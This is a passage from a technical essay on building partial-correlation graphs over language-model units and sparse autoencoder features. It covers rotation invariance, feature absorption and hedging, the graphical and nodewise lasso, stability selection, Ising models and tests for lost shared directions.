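The residual stream has no such surplus of units, but its coordinates are largely a matter of convention, and changing them changes the graph. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 3 and 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, each with variance 2, and a covariance of 1 between them. Their correlation is 0.5, so the graph gains an edge even though the activations contain the same information.

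Rotating the activations by a matrix $R$ turns $\Sigma$ into $R\Sigma R^{\mathsf T}$ and $\Omega$ into $R\Omega R^{\mathsf T}$. Rotating to the principal components of the activations makes both matrices diagonal, so the graph of partial correlations has no edges, although the model computes the same outputs. Elhage and colleagues note that word embeddings can be multiplied by any invertible matrix $M$, provided that the following weights absorb $M^{-1}$. A suitable $M$ can turn any non-singular covariance matrix into any other, and so produce any graph.

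In practice, training favours some coordinates. The usual optimiser, Adam, scales each parameter's update separately, so its path depends on the axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) demonstrates this on a small matrix-fitting task by changing the basis while holding the data and the starting point fixed. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs did not change Adam's result, but a general rotation changed the fitted matrix by about a third of its size. Ordinary gradient descent gave the same result after either kind of change. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that certain axes in trained language models have systematically different statistics from the rest.

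This preference doesn't seem to give two training runs the same coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m and fitted the rotation that best maps one copy's activations onto another's. The fitted rotation's distance from the identity matched that of a random rotation to within 0.1%. The distance would be about the same if the copies differed only in the order of their coordinates, which would change only the graph's labels. The evidence that the coordinates are mixed rather than just reordered comes mainly from a second test, in which the rotation's eigenvalues also matched those of random rotations. If McCann is right, a graph over residual coordinates describes one training run, and a second run of the same model could give a quite different graph.

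### Graphs that researchers have built

Neuroscientists have used partial correlation for years to separate direct from indirect links between recorded neurons. *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data* (2017) reports that the method was part of the winning entry in the First Neural Connectomics Challenge, but that it handles inputs from outside the recorded population no better than plain correlation does. Features are inputs of this kind because they affect many neurons without being nodes in the graph.

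Most published graphs of artificial networks use plain correlation. Examples include *Functional Network* (2022) for small feedforward networks, *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) for reinforcement learning agents, and *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) for models that take images and text. In *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025) list partial correlation as an option but choose plain correlation because it is easy to interpret and takes little computation for large networks.

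Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built the best-known graphs for language models in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. Their "neurons" are the entries of a layer's hidden state, 768 of them in GPT-2. For each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, they correlated every pair of entries across the tokens and used the correlations as edges, which gave about 10,000 graphs per model. They then trained a simple model (a *probe*) to predict from the graph how well the language model had predicted the text. On GPT-2, a linear probe on the correlations explained 85% of the variance in this score on new texts, and a small non-linear probe explained 91%. Probes on the activations themselves explained about 40%. A probe given only the strongest 1% of edges still explained over 60%.

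These results show that correlations between coordinates contain a lot of information about the text, but they don't show that individual edges mean anything. A 768-node graph has 294,528 distinct correlations, compared with 768 numbers in an activation vector. The covariance matrix in one set of coordinates also determines the covariance matrix in any other, so a flexible enough probe could do well even if the nodes were arbitrary.

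The evidence for particular nodes is stronger. Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs for two Qwen2.5 models and picked the 50 coordinates with the most connections. Nearly 40 of these were among the most connected on every text. Setting the best-connected 1% of coordinates in a middle layer to zero cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 45% and 70% across five model sizes. Zeroing a random 1% cut accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the most active coordinates cut it by at least 20%. Some of the hubs may be the "outlier dimensions" that earlier researchers found in residual streams. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that ablating those is also very damaging. If so, the graph has located the few coordinates that training singles out, and it provides little information about the others.

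Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, call these coordinates bookkeeping channels of a shared workspace rather than "neurons". They correlated the coordinates over the last tokens of 1,000 text samples, kept each coordinate's 20 strongest edges, and grouped the coordinates into communities. These communities accounted for more of each layer's response to small changes in its input than random groups of the same sizes did. But the same was true in all 32 layers of a model with random weights, and the margin was wider than in any trained model they tested. They recommend that anyone building such graphs report the same measurement on an untrained network. This would be a sensible control for partial correlations too.

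Ordinary partial correlation would not have worked for either design on large models, because it requires inverting the covariance matrix. A covariance matrix estimated from $N$ tokens has rank at most $N-1$. Zheng and colleagues' largest model has 5,120 coordinates and their longest texts have 1,024 tokens, while Fernando and Guitchounts had 1,000 samples for 4,096 coordinates. In both cases the estimated covariance has no inverse, even if the true one does.

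Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, come closer to conditional dependence. Their nodes are the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, and a head's activity is the length of the vector it writes to the residual stream. Since all heads read from the same stream, they regress the length of the residual-stream vector out of each head's activity before correlating the heads. They call this "partial" correlation, but it controls for one variable instead of all the other heads. The edges follow the model's wiring. Heads that share key and value weights had a mean absolute correlation of 0.36, against 0.18 for other pairs in the same layer. Controlling for one suspected common cause also avoids the fading that comes from controlling for a thousand units at once. However, a single length captures little of what the heads might be reading in common from a vector with 4,096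 entries.

### What sparse autoencoders repair

An ideal sparse autoencoder would handle all of these examples. For the three features at 120 degrees, it would have three entries, one per direction, and the graph would correctly show them as unrelated. For the mixing neuron, it would replace the three neurons with two features, which would remove the false edge. Rotating the residual stream wouldn't matter either, because rotating the autoencoder's weights to match leaves every feature's activation unchanged. McCann's experiment supports this. An autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia-70m reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant would, but after the fitted rotation it did almost as well as on the copy it was trained on.

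Singular covariance makes a layer harder to handle. An autoencoder computes many more features than its input has dimensions, so the values before its non-linear function have a singular covariance, as in the feedforward block. But very few features are active on any one token, usually far fewer than the input has dimensions. Their values therefore don't determine the input, so two features can still be either dependent or independent given the others.

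Real autoencoders fall short of this ideal, and each way in which they do so changes the graph.

### How shared structure returns

*Feature splitting* replaces one feature with several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B. In one autoencoder they found two for the letter L, one for words starting with a capital L and one for words starting with a lowercase l. Such a pair is easy to recognise by reading examples but hard to find by correlation, because two features that never fire together and each fire on 1% of tokens correlate at only −0.01. Splitting also weakens edges to other features. When a rare feature splits evenly into $n$ parts that never fire together, each part keeps about $1/\sqrt n$ of the original's correlation with a third feature, provided the third feature is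 equally related to all the parts. With a hundred parts, each would keep about a tenth of the correlation.

Chanin and colleagues found a less obvious effect, *absorption*, in a feature that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fires there instead, and it includes a component of the "starts with S" direction. Removing this second feature strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but removing everything in it except the "starts with S" component had no significant effect. Absorption lets the autoencoder use one active feature instead of two with no loss of accuracy.

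They reproduced this in a toy model in which a general feature fires on 25% of inputs and a specific feature fires on 5%, always together with the general one. The two true features correlate at 0.40. After absorption, the autoencoder's general entry fires only when the specific feature is absent, which is on 20% of inputs, and the two entries correlate at −0.11. Controlling for the other features in the toy model doesn't change this, because they are independent. An edge between the two entries would therefore have the wrong sign, suggesting that the features compete when the specific one implies the general one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They consider their measure an underestimate, because it counts only cases where the main feature does not fire at all and a single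 other feature takes its place.

Making the autoencoder narrower reduces absorption but causes *hedging*. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how an autoencoder with no entry to spare for a feature can lower its reconstruction error by mixing a little of that feature into the entries for correlated ones. Chanin et al. trained an autoencoder with a single entry on a general and a specific feature. The entry mostly followed the general feature, but it also aligned with the specific one, about a quarter as strongly. When the features were anticorrelated, the entry instead picked up a negative component of the other feature.

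Hedging matters for the graph because it recreates the shared direction that the autoencoder was supposed to remove. Suppose two uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, both correlate at 0.2 with a third feature that also has variance 1 but has no entry of its own. If the entry for each of the first two picks up a quarter of the third, the two entries correlate at 0.14. Many entries could pick up the same missing feature and so vary together, as neurons do. In autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. Widening the autoencoder reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no width avoids both problems.

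Some features also fire together because of what they represent. In a LessWrong post, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of autoencoder features were active on the same token in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and compared the counts with those expected if the features were independent. Most features looked independent, but a small fraction formed clusters. In one Gemma cluster, which covers quantities, a feature for "some of" and a feature for "all of" are both active on phrases such as "many of", and their relative strengths vary with the meaning. In other clusters, features for different senses of a word such as "how" fire together when the text is ambiguous.

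The quantity cluster has a hub feature, which is active in every case, and other features that are more specific. In a conditional-dependence graph, the hub could behave like the mixing neuron. If exactly one specific feature fired in each case, and the hub fired at the same strength as that feature, the hub would equal the sum of the specific features and the covariance matrix would again be singular. With a little noise, controlling for the hub would produce strong negative edges between the specific features.

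Clarke and colleagues found fewer and smaller clusters in wider autoencoders, and they take this as reassuring evidence that features become more independent as width grows. But absorption also grows with width, and it makes related features fire together less often by silencing one of them. Splitting can have a similar effect. Some of the apparent independence may therefore come from the autoencoder dividing related features into entries that exclude each other, and counts of joint activity can't distinguish these entries from unrelated features.

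Finally, an autoencoder's reconstruction always leaves an error, which is not a node in the graph. Even extremely wide autoencoders appear to miss features, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso note, and a feature that lies entirely in the error acts as an unobserved common cause. If two recorded features both depend on it, controlling for the other recorded features may not remove the edge between them. One could also control for the coordinates of the error vector, without drawing edges to them. This would remove whatever part of the missing feature is a linear function of the error, but it would add hundreds or thousands of predictors to every regression.

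## Estimating the graph

So far, most of the partial correlations have been calculated exactly from a known covariance matrix. In practice a researcher has only a sample of tokens, and nearly every partial correlation estimated from it differs slightly from zero. Estimating a graph therefore also requires deciding which edges to keep. Most methods decide by assuming that the true graph has few edges. A direction shared by many units violates this assumption, and what happens to it in the estimated graph depends on the method.

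A convenient test case is a hundred neurons in which every pair correlates at 0.5. All 4,950 pairs have a partial correlation of 0.01, so the correct graph connects every pair with a weak edge.

### Inversion with shrinkage

The simplest estimator inverts the sample covariance matrix $S$ and rescales the result. This takes about $p^3$ operations for $p$ units, which is manageable when $p$ is several thousand. The estimator fails when there are more units than tokens. Nguyen and Basu (2026) note in *LARGE* that it can be unstable for large $p$ even when the inverse exists.

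Shrinkage addresses both problems by moving $S$ part of the way towards a simpler matrix. For units rescaled to variance 1, a common choice is

$$S_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha I,$$

which multiplies every correlation by $1-\alpha$. In the test case, $\alpha = 0.2$ lowers the correlations from 0.5 to 0.4, but the partial correlations only fall from 0.01 to 0.00995. The variance along the shared direction falls from 50.5 to 40.6, so most of the direction survives.

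Shrinkage produces no exact zeros, so the researcher still needs a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.05 on the partial correlations deletes all 4,950 edges among the 100 units, while the same cut-off on the plain correlations would keep them all. Among $p$ equally correlated units, each partial correlation is below $1/(p-1)$ however strong the shared feature is, so a cut-off of 0.05 removes from the graph any direction that 21 or more units share equally.

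### The graphical lasso

The graphical lasso estimates the precision matrix and removes edges in a single step. It chooses the positive definite matrix $\Omega$ that maximises

$$\log\det\Omega - \operatorname{tr}(S\Omega) - \rho\sum_{i\neq j}|\Omega_{ij}|.$$

The first two terms are the Gaussian log-likelihood, up to constants. The third is a penalty that pushes some entries to exactly zero, and the researcher sets its strength $\rho$. Some versions also penalise the diagonal.

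Let $W = \Omega^{-1}$ be the fitted covariance matrix. If an edge joins $i$ and $j$, $W_{ij}$ differs from the sample covariance $S_{ij}$ by exactly $\rho$, in the direction that weakens the edge. Otherwise, they differ by at most $\rho$.

With unlimited data and $\rho = 0.1$, the graphical lasso therefore shrinks every correlation in the test case from 0.5 to 0.4. Inverting the resulting matrix gives 4,950 edges of 0.00995, the same result as shrinkage with $\alpha = 0.2$. Edges of 0.01 survive a penalty of 0.1 because the penalty acts on the covariances, which are fifty times larger than the partial correlations. The graph stays complete until $\rho$ reaches 0.5, when all the edges disappear together. A moderate penalty therefore keeps the shared direction, but applying a cut-off of 0.05 afterwards deletes it.

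Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, gave the standard algorithm. It starts from $S$ and runs a penalised regression of each unit in turn on all the others. The covariances among the predictors come from the current $W$, and their covariances with the target come from $S$. After each regression, the algorithm writes the fitted covariances into that unit's row and column of $W$. It repeats the cycle until $W$ stops changing. Their program solved a problem with 1,000 variables in about a minute on a computer of the time.

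The time needed to estimate a graph over $p$ units is roughly proportional to $p^3$ for sparse graphs and can grow as $p^4$ for dense ones (Mazumder and Hastie, 2011, *Exact Covariance Thresholding into Connected Components for large-scale Graphical Lasso*). Even at the lower rate, a graph over 131,000 SAE features would take over two million times as long to estimate as one over 1,000 units.

Mazumder and Hastie also proved that correlation screening can divide the problem without changing the answer. Screening links every two units whose sample covariance exceeds $\rho$ in absolute value, then finds the connected components, which are groups of units connected by chains of links. The graph estimated by the graphical lasso at penalty $\rho$ has exactly the same components, so one can solve each of them separately. Units whose covariances exceed $\rho$ because of a shared direction all fall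 into one component, so screening can't break their part of the problem into smaller ones.

The result applies to whole components, so it does not justify discarding each weakly correlated pair before the fit, which can change the answer. In the earlier example of two neurons with one feature each and a third that carries both, the first two neurons have no correlation but a partial correlation of −0.36. Screening by components keeps all three together, while a pairwise filter would rule out the edge between the first two in advance.

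The penalty improves this particular graph. At $\rho = 0.1$, with the neurons rescaled to variance 1, the edge between the two neurons that share no feature shrinks from −0.36 to −0.09. That edge disappears once $\rho$ exceeds 0.14, while the two edges to the mixing neuron remain until $\rho$ reaches 0.52.

The graphical lasso does worse on the earlier hub example, where each of the ninety-nine neurons has an edge of 0.1 to the unit that records their shared feature and almost no edge to any other neuron. With $\rho = 0.1$, it shrinks the hub's correlations with the neurons so much that the hub no longer explains all of the correlation among them. The fitted hub edges fall to 0.04, and an edge of about 0.009 appears between every pair of neurons, 4,851 in total. A cut-off of 0.05 would keep the hub's edges in the exact graph, but it removes every edge from the fitted one.

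Heinävaara, Leppä-aho and colleagues (2016), in *On the inconsistency of ℓ1-penalised sparse precision matrix estimation*, simulated two independent variables and ten others that were linear combinations of them plus a little noise. They favoured the penalised methods by setting each penalty so that the graph had the correct number of edges. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 or less, the graphical lasso still did little better than random guessing, and more data did not help. Inverting the sample covariance and keeping the largest entries did much better. Low noise makes the correct precision entries very large, so the penalty on them outweighs the likelihood. Layers in which some units are nearly linear functions of others are at risk of the same failure.

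### The nodewise lasso

The nodewise lasso replaces the single large problem with $p$ separate regressions. For unit $i$, it finds the coefficients $\theta_j$ on the other units that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(x_{ti} - \sum_{j\ne i}\theta_j x_{tj}\Big)^2 + \rho\sum_{j\neq i}|\theta_j|,$$

where $t$ runs over $n$ tokens. The units with non-zero coefficients are the estimated neighbours of unit $i$. Without a penalty, $\theta_j$ would estimate $-\Omega_{ij}/\Omega_{ii}$, which is zero exactly when the partial correlation is zero.

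Each pair of units has two regressions, one predicting each unit, and their results can differ. The "and" rule draws an edge only if each unit is selected as a predictor of the other, and the "or" rule draws one if either is. Meinshausen and Bühlmann, who introduced the method in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006), found little difference between the rules. Each regression takes about $np\min(n,p)$ operations, and the regressions can run in parallel on separate machines, which makes the method attractive for large sets of SAE features.

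With unlimited data and $\rho = 0.1$, each regression in the test case keeps all ninety-nine predictors and lowers their coefficients from 0.01 to 0.008. The nodewise lasso also finds the hub correctly. A neuron's regression gives the hub a coefficient of 0.61, and the neuron's residual has a covariance of 0.07 with any other neuron, below the penalty. Drton and Maathuis report that in some Gaussian examples, given enough data, the nodewise lasso finds the right graph whenever the graphical lasso does, and sometimes when the graphical lasso does not.

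| Units | Exact graph | Graphical lasso, $\rho = 0.1$ | Nodewise lasso, $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons sharing a feature | 4,950 edges of 0.01 | 4,950 edges of 0.01 | 4,950 edges |
| 99 such neurons and a hub | 99 edges of 0.1 | 99 edges of 0.04 and 4,851 of 0.009 | 99 edges |
| Two unrelated neurons and a mixing neuron | two edges of 0.60, one of −0.36 | two edges of 0.41, one of −0.09 | 3 edges |

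Samples are limited, however, and the nodewise lasso is known for its results on graphs very unlike the test case. Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated 1,000 variables, each with at most four neighbours and partial correlations of around 0.25. From 600 observations, the method found 1,109 of the 1,747 edges and added only two false ones. If 1,000 units instead share one direction and have pairwise correlations of 0.5, each unit has 999 neighbours, and its partial correlation with each is 0.001.

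Their proof that the method finds the right graph requires the number of neighbours to grow more slowly than the number of observations. It also requires every partial correlation to exceed a minimum, which is higher when units have more neighbours. When $p$ units share one direction equally, both conditions hold only if the number of tokens grows faster than $p^3$. The method might work with fewer tokens than the proof requires, but $p^3$ is steeper than the roughly $p^2$ tokens needed to test each edge.

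With 1,000 tokens and $\rho = 0.1$, each regression in the test case would keep only about 37 of the 99 predictors, according to a rough calculation that treats the predictors' sampling errors as independent and normal. These 37 would explain about 47% of the target's variance, close to the 49.5% that all 99 could explain with unlimited data. A regression on a second sample would also keep about 37, but only about 14 would be the same. The regression therefore captures the shared direction, but which neurons represent it in the graph depends on chance.

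### Choosing the penalty

Cross-validation, the usual way to set a penalty in regression, picks the value that best predicts held-out data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed that the best penalty for prediction is too weak for finding a variable's neighbours in the graph. Even when only one pair of variables is correlated and all the others are independent, the probability of selecting a wrong neighbourhood approaches 1 as the sample and the number of variables grow. A weak penalty does little harm to a direction shared by many units, because the edges between those units are real, but it admits false edges elsewhere.

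Information criteria add a cost for each edge. Foygel and Drton (2010), in *Extended Bayesian Information Criteria for Gaussian Graphical Models*, recommend choosing the graph $E$ that minimises

$$-2\,\ell(E) + |E|\log n + 4\gamma\,|E|\log p,$$

where $\ell(E)$ is the best log-likelihood that the graph allows and $|E|$ is its number of edges. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the ordinary Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which tends to keep too many edges when there are many variables. In their simulations, $\gamma = 0.5$ was a good compromise. It sharply reduced false edges compared with the BIC and cross-validation, but it missed more of the true ones when the graph had many weak edges.

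A direction shared by many units produces only weak edges, which the extended BIC tends to remove. With 100 units, 1,000 tokens and $\gamma = 0.5$, its penalty per edge is $\log 1000 + 2\log 100 = 16.1$. If every sample correlation is exactly 0.5, a graph can be built by adding units one at a time and linking each to some earlier units that are already linked to one another. A unit's sixth link improves the fit by 20.6, which exceeds the penalty, but its seventh improves it by only 15.7. The best graph of this kind has 579 edges, under an eighth of the true number. With fewer than about 215,000 tokens, the criterion would still favor deleting edges from the complete graph.

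Many different graphs with 579 edges have the same score. In one, six neurons are hubs connected to all the others. In another, the neurons form a line and each is linked to the six before it. The first graph preserves a correlation of 0.43 between neurons that aren't hubs, while the second implies almost no correlation between the two ends of the line. Any six neurons could be the hubs, and the line could be in any order. A researcher who saw either graph might well describe an architecture that the network doesn't have.

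Using a single penalty for the whole graph is also a problem because variables differ in how much of their variance the others leave unexplained. Nguyen and Basu show that it can keep too many edges in one part of a network and too few in another. The usual remedy is to rescale every variable to variance 1, but they cite simulations by Carter and colleagues in which rescaling made the correct graph impossible to recover at any penalty. Nguyen and Basu's method estimates each variable's unexplained variance during the fit and sets a separate penalty for each variable.

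### Stability selection

When edges change between samples, one natural response is to keep only those that recur. Stability selection, as Faletto and Bien (2022) describe it in *Cluster Stability Selection*, runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the predictors whose selection frequency exceeds a threshold.

This is a sensible defence against false edges, but it works against a shared direction. In the test case with 1,000 tokens, each half has 500, and the lasso at $\rho = 0.1$ selects a given predictor in about 30% of halves on average. By the same rough calculation as before, about 15 of the ninety-nine predictors pass a threshold of 60%, and about 2 pass one of 90%. These pass because of chance features of the full sample that carry over to its halves, so with a fresh sample, mostly different predictors would pass.

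Faletto and Bien proved a more extreme version of this effect. In their model, the target depends on a hidden variable and, more weakly, on a directly observed one. The researcher also has two equally noisy copies of the hidden variable. As the sample grows and the noise in the copies shrinks at a suitable rate, each copy's selection frequency tends to one half and the directly observed variable's tends to 1, so stability selection ranks the least useful of the three predictors first.

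Faletto and Bien's theorem covers copies that correlate almost perfectly, so one is enough for the lasso. At a correlation of 0.5, each extra neuron still adds information and the lasso keeps dozens, so any two neurons compete less, but each competes with many more. Their simulation falls between these extremes, with 200 observations and ten copies that each correlated at 0.9 with the hidden variable. The lasso again selected many of the weaker predictors more often than the copies.

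As a remedy, *Cluster Stability Selection* proposes counting how often the lasso selects any member of a group of correlated predictors, and replacing an important group with a weighted average of its members. In the test case, the ninety-nine predictors would form one group from which the lasso nearly always selects a member, and their average would be a good estimate of the shared feature. However, the researcher has to supply or estimate the groups beforehand.

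*A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) keeps the predictors separate and weights the penalty by a ranking of their predictive power. This should help when correlated predictors differ in predictive power. The neurons in the test case predict equally well, so sampling error would determine their ranking too.

### Where activations break the assumptions

These calculations assume independent Gaussian observations, but activations depart from that in several ways. When Meinshausen and Bühlmann added a small amount of heavy-tailed noise to Gaussian data, the share of false edges under the "or" rule rose only from 0.8% to 1.4%. SAE features are a much harder case because they are exactly zero on nearly every token.

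Suppose two unrelated features each fire on 10 of 10,000 tokens, about the average rate in the Gemma 2 27B dictionary described earlier, and always at the same strength. They have about a 1% chance of firing together at least once, and a single coincidence gives them a sample correlation of about 0.1. Under the usual formula, that is ten standard errors from zero, so a test designed for Gaussian data would accept the correlation as real with near certainty. A dictionary of 131,000 such features has 8.6 billion pairs, and about 86 million of them would fire together at least once by chance. The number of tokens on which both features fire is a better guide to an edge's reliability than the total number of tokens.

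Rescaling features to unit variance matters more when they are rare. A feature that fires at strength 1 on one token in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001. If a second feature fires on the same tokens at the same strength, their covariance is also about 0.0001, far below any penalty that suits common features. Rescaling raises that covariance to 1, but it amplifies accidental coincidences between rare features just as much.

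These methods also assume that cases are independent, as Epskamp and Fried point out, and neighbouring tokens are not. If two unrelated units each correlate at 0.9 from one token to the next, and that correlation decays geometrically with distance, 10,000 consecutive tokens give only about as precise an estimate of the correlation between the units as 1,050 independent tokens would. An information criterion that uses 10,000 as the sample size therefore overstates the improvement in fit about tenfold and admits false edges. Stability selection has a similar problem if it draws tokens at random, because both halves then contain tokens from the same passages and will show the same chance correlations. Drawing whole documents would avoid this.

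The graphical lasso still has a unique solution when there are more units than tokens. The nodewise lasso also works, but each unit's regression generally selects no more predictors than there are tokens. A direction shared by 1,000 units implies 999 neighbours for each unit, so a regression on 500 tokens cannot select them all, whatever the penalty.

### The Ising model

One way to handle exact zeros is to record only whether each unit is on or off. The Ising model gives each pattern of such units a probability

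$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,x_i x_j\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is $1$ if unit $i$ is on and $-1$ if it is off. The number $b_i$ sets how often unit $i$ fires, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ takes the place of the precision entry. The probabilities must sum to 1, which for a hundred units means a sum over $2^{100}$ patterns, so computing the likelihood directly is out of the question.

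Pseudo-likelihood avoids this sum. It multiplies together the probability of each unit's state given all the others, and each of these needs only two cases, on and off. The log-odds that unit $i$ is on are

$$2b_i + 2\sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}x_j,$$

which is a logistic regression of unit $i$ on the rest. A lasso penalty removes weak couplings, as before. One can run the regressions separately and combine them with the "and" or "or" rule, or fit them jointly so that both regressions for a pair share one coupling. Drton and Maathuis report that the two approaches gave very similar results in practice.

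The result for a shared direction is much the same here as in the Gaussian case. Suppose a hidden, normally distributed feature pushes a hundred units on or off together. If the model makes the units independent given the feature, summing over the feature's possible values leaves an Ising model in which every pair has the same positive coupling. For units that are on half the time and correlate at 0.5, that coupling is only about 0.013. The graph is again complete, but a modest cut-off would delete its edges. Reducing activations to on or off also discards their strengths, which carried much of the meaning in the cluster of quantity features in Gemma.

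Reading a missing coupling as conditional independence relies on the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which Drton and Maathuis state for distributions that give every pattern a positive probability. Some SAEs violate this condition because they keep the $k$ largest features on each token and set the rest to zero. If exactly $k$ features are always on, the states of all but one feature determine whether the remaining one is on.

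The smallest example has three features, exactly one of which is on at any time, each equally often. Setting every coupling to zero describes the three possible patterns perfectly. But a zero coupling no longer means conditional independence, because when the third feature is off, exactly one of the first two must be on, so each determines the other.

When the number of active features is fixed, a direction that all features share equally also can't be detected. Such a direction adds the same constant to every coupling. The sum of $x_i x_j$ over all pairs depends only on how many features are on, so if that number never changes, the constant leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The pseudo-likelihood also has no maximum without a penalty. The number of other active features perfectly predicts each logistic regression's target, so the fit keeps improving as the couplings become more negative.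 A penalty stops this, but the size of the negative couplings then depends on the penalty.

An upper limit on the number of active features is less restrictive than a fixed number because it allows fewer features to be on, but every pattern above the limit is still impossible. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which fits an Ising model to SAE features, gives such a limit as one way to enforce sparsity. Absorption can create impossible patterns even without a limit, since a general feature such as "starts with S" may never fire together with the specific feature that has absorbed part of it. The best-fitting coupling for that pair is infinitely negative unless a penalty keeps it finite.

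Restricting the graph to a subset of the features removes the perfect prediction, because the number of active features in the subset varies from token to token. If the subset has at most $k$ members and the dictionary is large, the limit on active features no longer rules out any pattern of activity within the subset. However, the omitted features can then act as hidden common causes of those that remain.

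## Detecting and keeping shared structure

A graph can be empty when its units are unrelated or when they all carry one strong feature. The activations differ between these cases, and a few tests that need little compute show whether a graph has lost a shared direction. The expected results below are for the test case of a hundred neurons with every pair correlated at 0.5.

### Tests for a lost direction

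One test is to estimate the graph again on fewer units. In a random set of ten neurons, every partial correlation is 0.1, compared with 0.01 in the full set. A direct edge changes much less. Suppose two of the neurons also share a signal that no other neuron carries, so that their noise terms correlate at 0.3. Their partial correlation is 0.37 among ten neurons and 0.31 among a hundred, and it would approach 0.3 as the layer grew.

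A random set of ten includes a given pair only about once in 110 draws, so a test of one edge should always include its two neurons and draw the other eight at random. For the graph as a whole, the average partial correlation is more useful than any single edge. A sample of 1,000 tokens is far too small to detect an edge of 0.01, but it gives the average over all 4,950 pairs to within about 1%. (If some loadings are negative, the signs of those neurons need flipping first, or the edges will cancel in the average.)

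A single intermediary can also weaken an edge. If two neurons correlate only because both follow a third, their edge vanishes when the conditioning set includes the third, which happens in about 8% of draws, and keeps its full strength otherwise. If they correlate because of a shared direction, the edge has about the same strength with every conditioning set of ten neurons.

Another test fits new regressions that predict a neuron from its neighbours in the graph and from all the other neurons, then compares how much variance each explains on held-out tokens. If a cut-off of 0.05 has deleted every edge, the neuron has no neighbours and none of its variance is explained, while the other ninety-nine neurons explain 49.5%. The test is good at detecting a complete loss of edges but poor at detecting a partial one, because any nine of the other neurons already explain 45%.

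A stricter test compares the observed covariance with the covariance the graph implies, which is the matrix that best fits the data among those whose inverse is zero wherever the graph has no edge. An empty graph over the hundred neurons implies a variance of 1 in every direction, but the observed variance along the shared direction is 50.5. Sampling error can't explain this gap, because with 1,000 tokens, the largest variance in any direction across a hundred unrelated units would be only about 1.7.

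This test can also separate the two graphs of 579 edges that the extended BIC scored equally.

| Graph over the 100 neurons | Edges | Variance of a typical neuron explained by its neighbours | Implied variance along the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| A line, each neuron linked to the six before it | 579 | 46% | 22 |
| Six hubs linked to all the others | 579 | 43% | 44 |
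| Complete | 4,950 | 49.5% | 50.5 |

The line predicts a typical neuron slightly better than the hubs do, but it loses more than half of the variance along the shared direction. Predictions within small neighbourhoods can be nearly perfect even when the structure that spans the layer is lost.

Testing whether the edges are direct requires a null model, which is artificial data that lack direct edges but otherwise resemble the real data. A common method, also used for some graphs over SAE features, is to shuffle each unit's activations separately across tokens. This removes the shared direction as well as any direct edges. With 1,000 tokens and a penalty of 0.1, the nodewise lasso selects about 37 neighbours per neuron in the test case and about 0.15 in the shuffled data. Almost every edge in the test case would therefore look significant, although none is direct.

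A better null model keeps the common factors and removes only the direct edges. One way to build it is to fit a factor model, which describes the covariance as a low-rank matrix plus a diagonal one, simulate the same number of tokens from it, and estimate the graph in the same way. In the test case, the simulated data would also give about 37 neighbours per neuron, so the edges in the real graph would not be evidence of direct relations. But the pair whose noise correlates at 0.3 would still stand out, by about nine standard errors of its partial correlation.

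A null model with too many factors reproduces the direct edges it is meant to test for, because a factor that acts on only two neurons produces the same covariance as a direct edge between them. Gaussian simulations also match SAE features poorly. One could set simulated values below a threshold to zero, so that each simulated feature fires as often as the real one, and then adjust the factors until the correlations match again.

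All of these tests rely on covariances, so they can't detect features whose contributions to the covariance cancel, such as the three features at 120 degrees to one another.

### Giving the shared direction its own term

A cut-off loses a shared direction because it is applied to each entry of the precision matrix separately. The sparse plus low-rank model avoids this by using one matrix for direct edges and another for shared directions.

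To derive it, suppose that the observed units $x$ and some hidden variables $y$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Write their joint precision matrix in blocks:

$$\begin{pmatrix} K & C \\ C^{\mathsf T} & M \end{pmatrix}.$$

The block $K$ holds the relations among observed units once all the other variables, including the hidden ones, are known. $C$ links observed units to hidden variables, and $M$ describes the hidden variables. The joint density is proportional to $e^{-q/2}$, where

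$$q = x^{\mathsf T}Kx + 2x^{\mathsf T}Cy + y^{\mathsf T}My.$$

Completing the square in $y$ gives

$$q = (y + M^{-1}C^{\mathsf T}x)^{\mathsf T} M\, (y + M^{-1}C^{\mathsf T}x) + x^{\mathsf T}(K - CM^{-1}C^{\mathsf T})\,x.$$

To get the density of the observed units alone, integrate over every value of $y$. The first term then contributes the same constant for every $x$, because $x$ only shifts the point around which $y$ varies. The second term remains, so the precision matrix of the observed units is

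$$\Omega = K - L, \qquad L = CM^{-1}C^{\mathsf T}.$$

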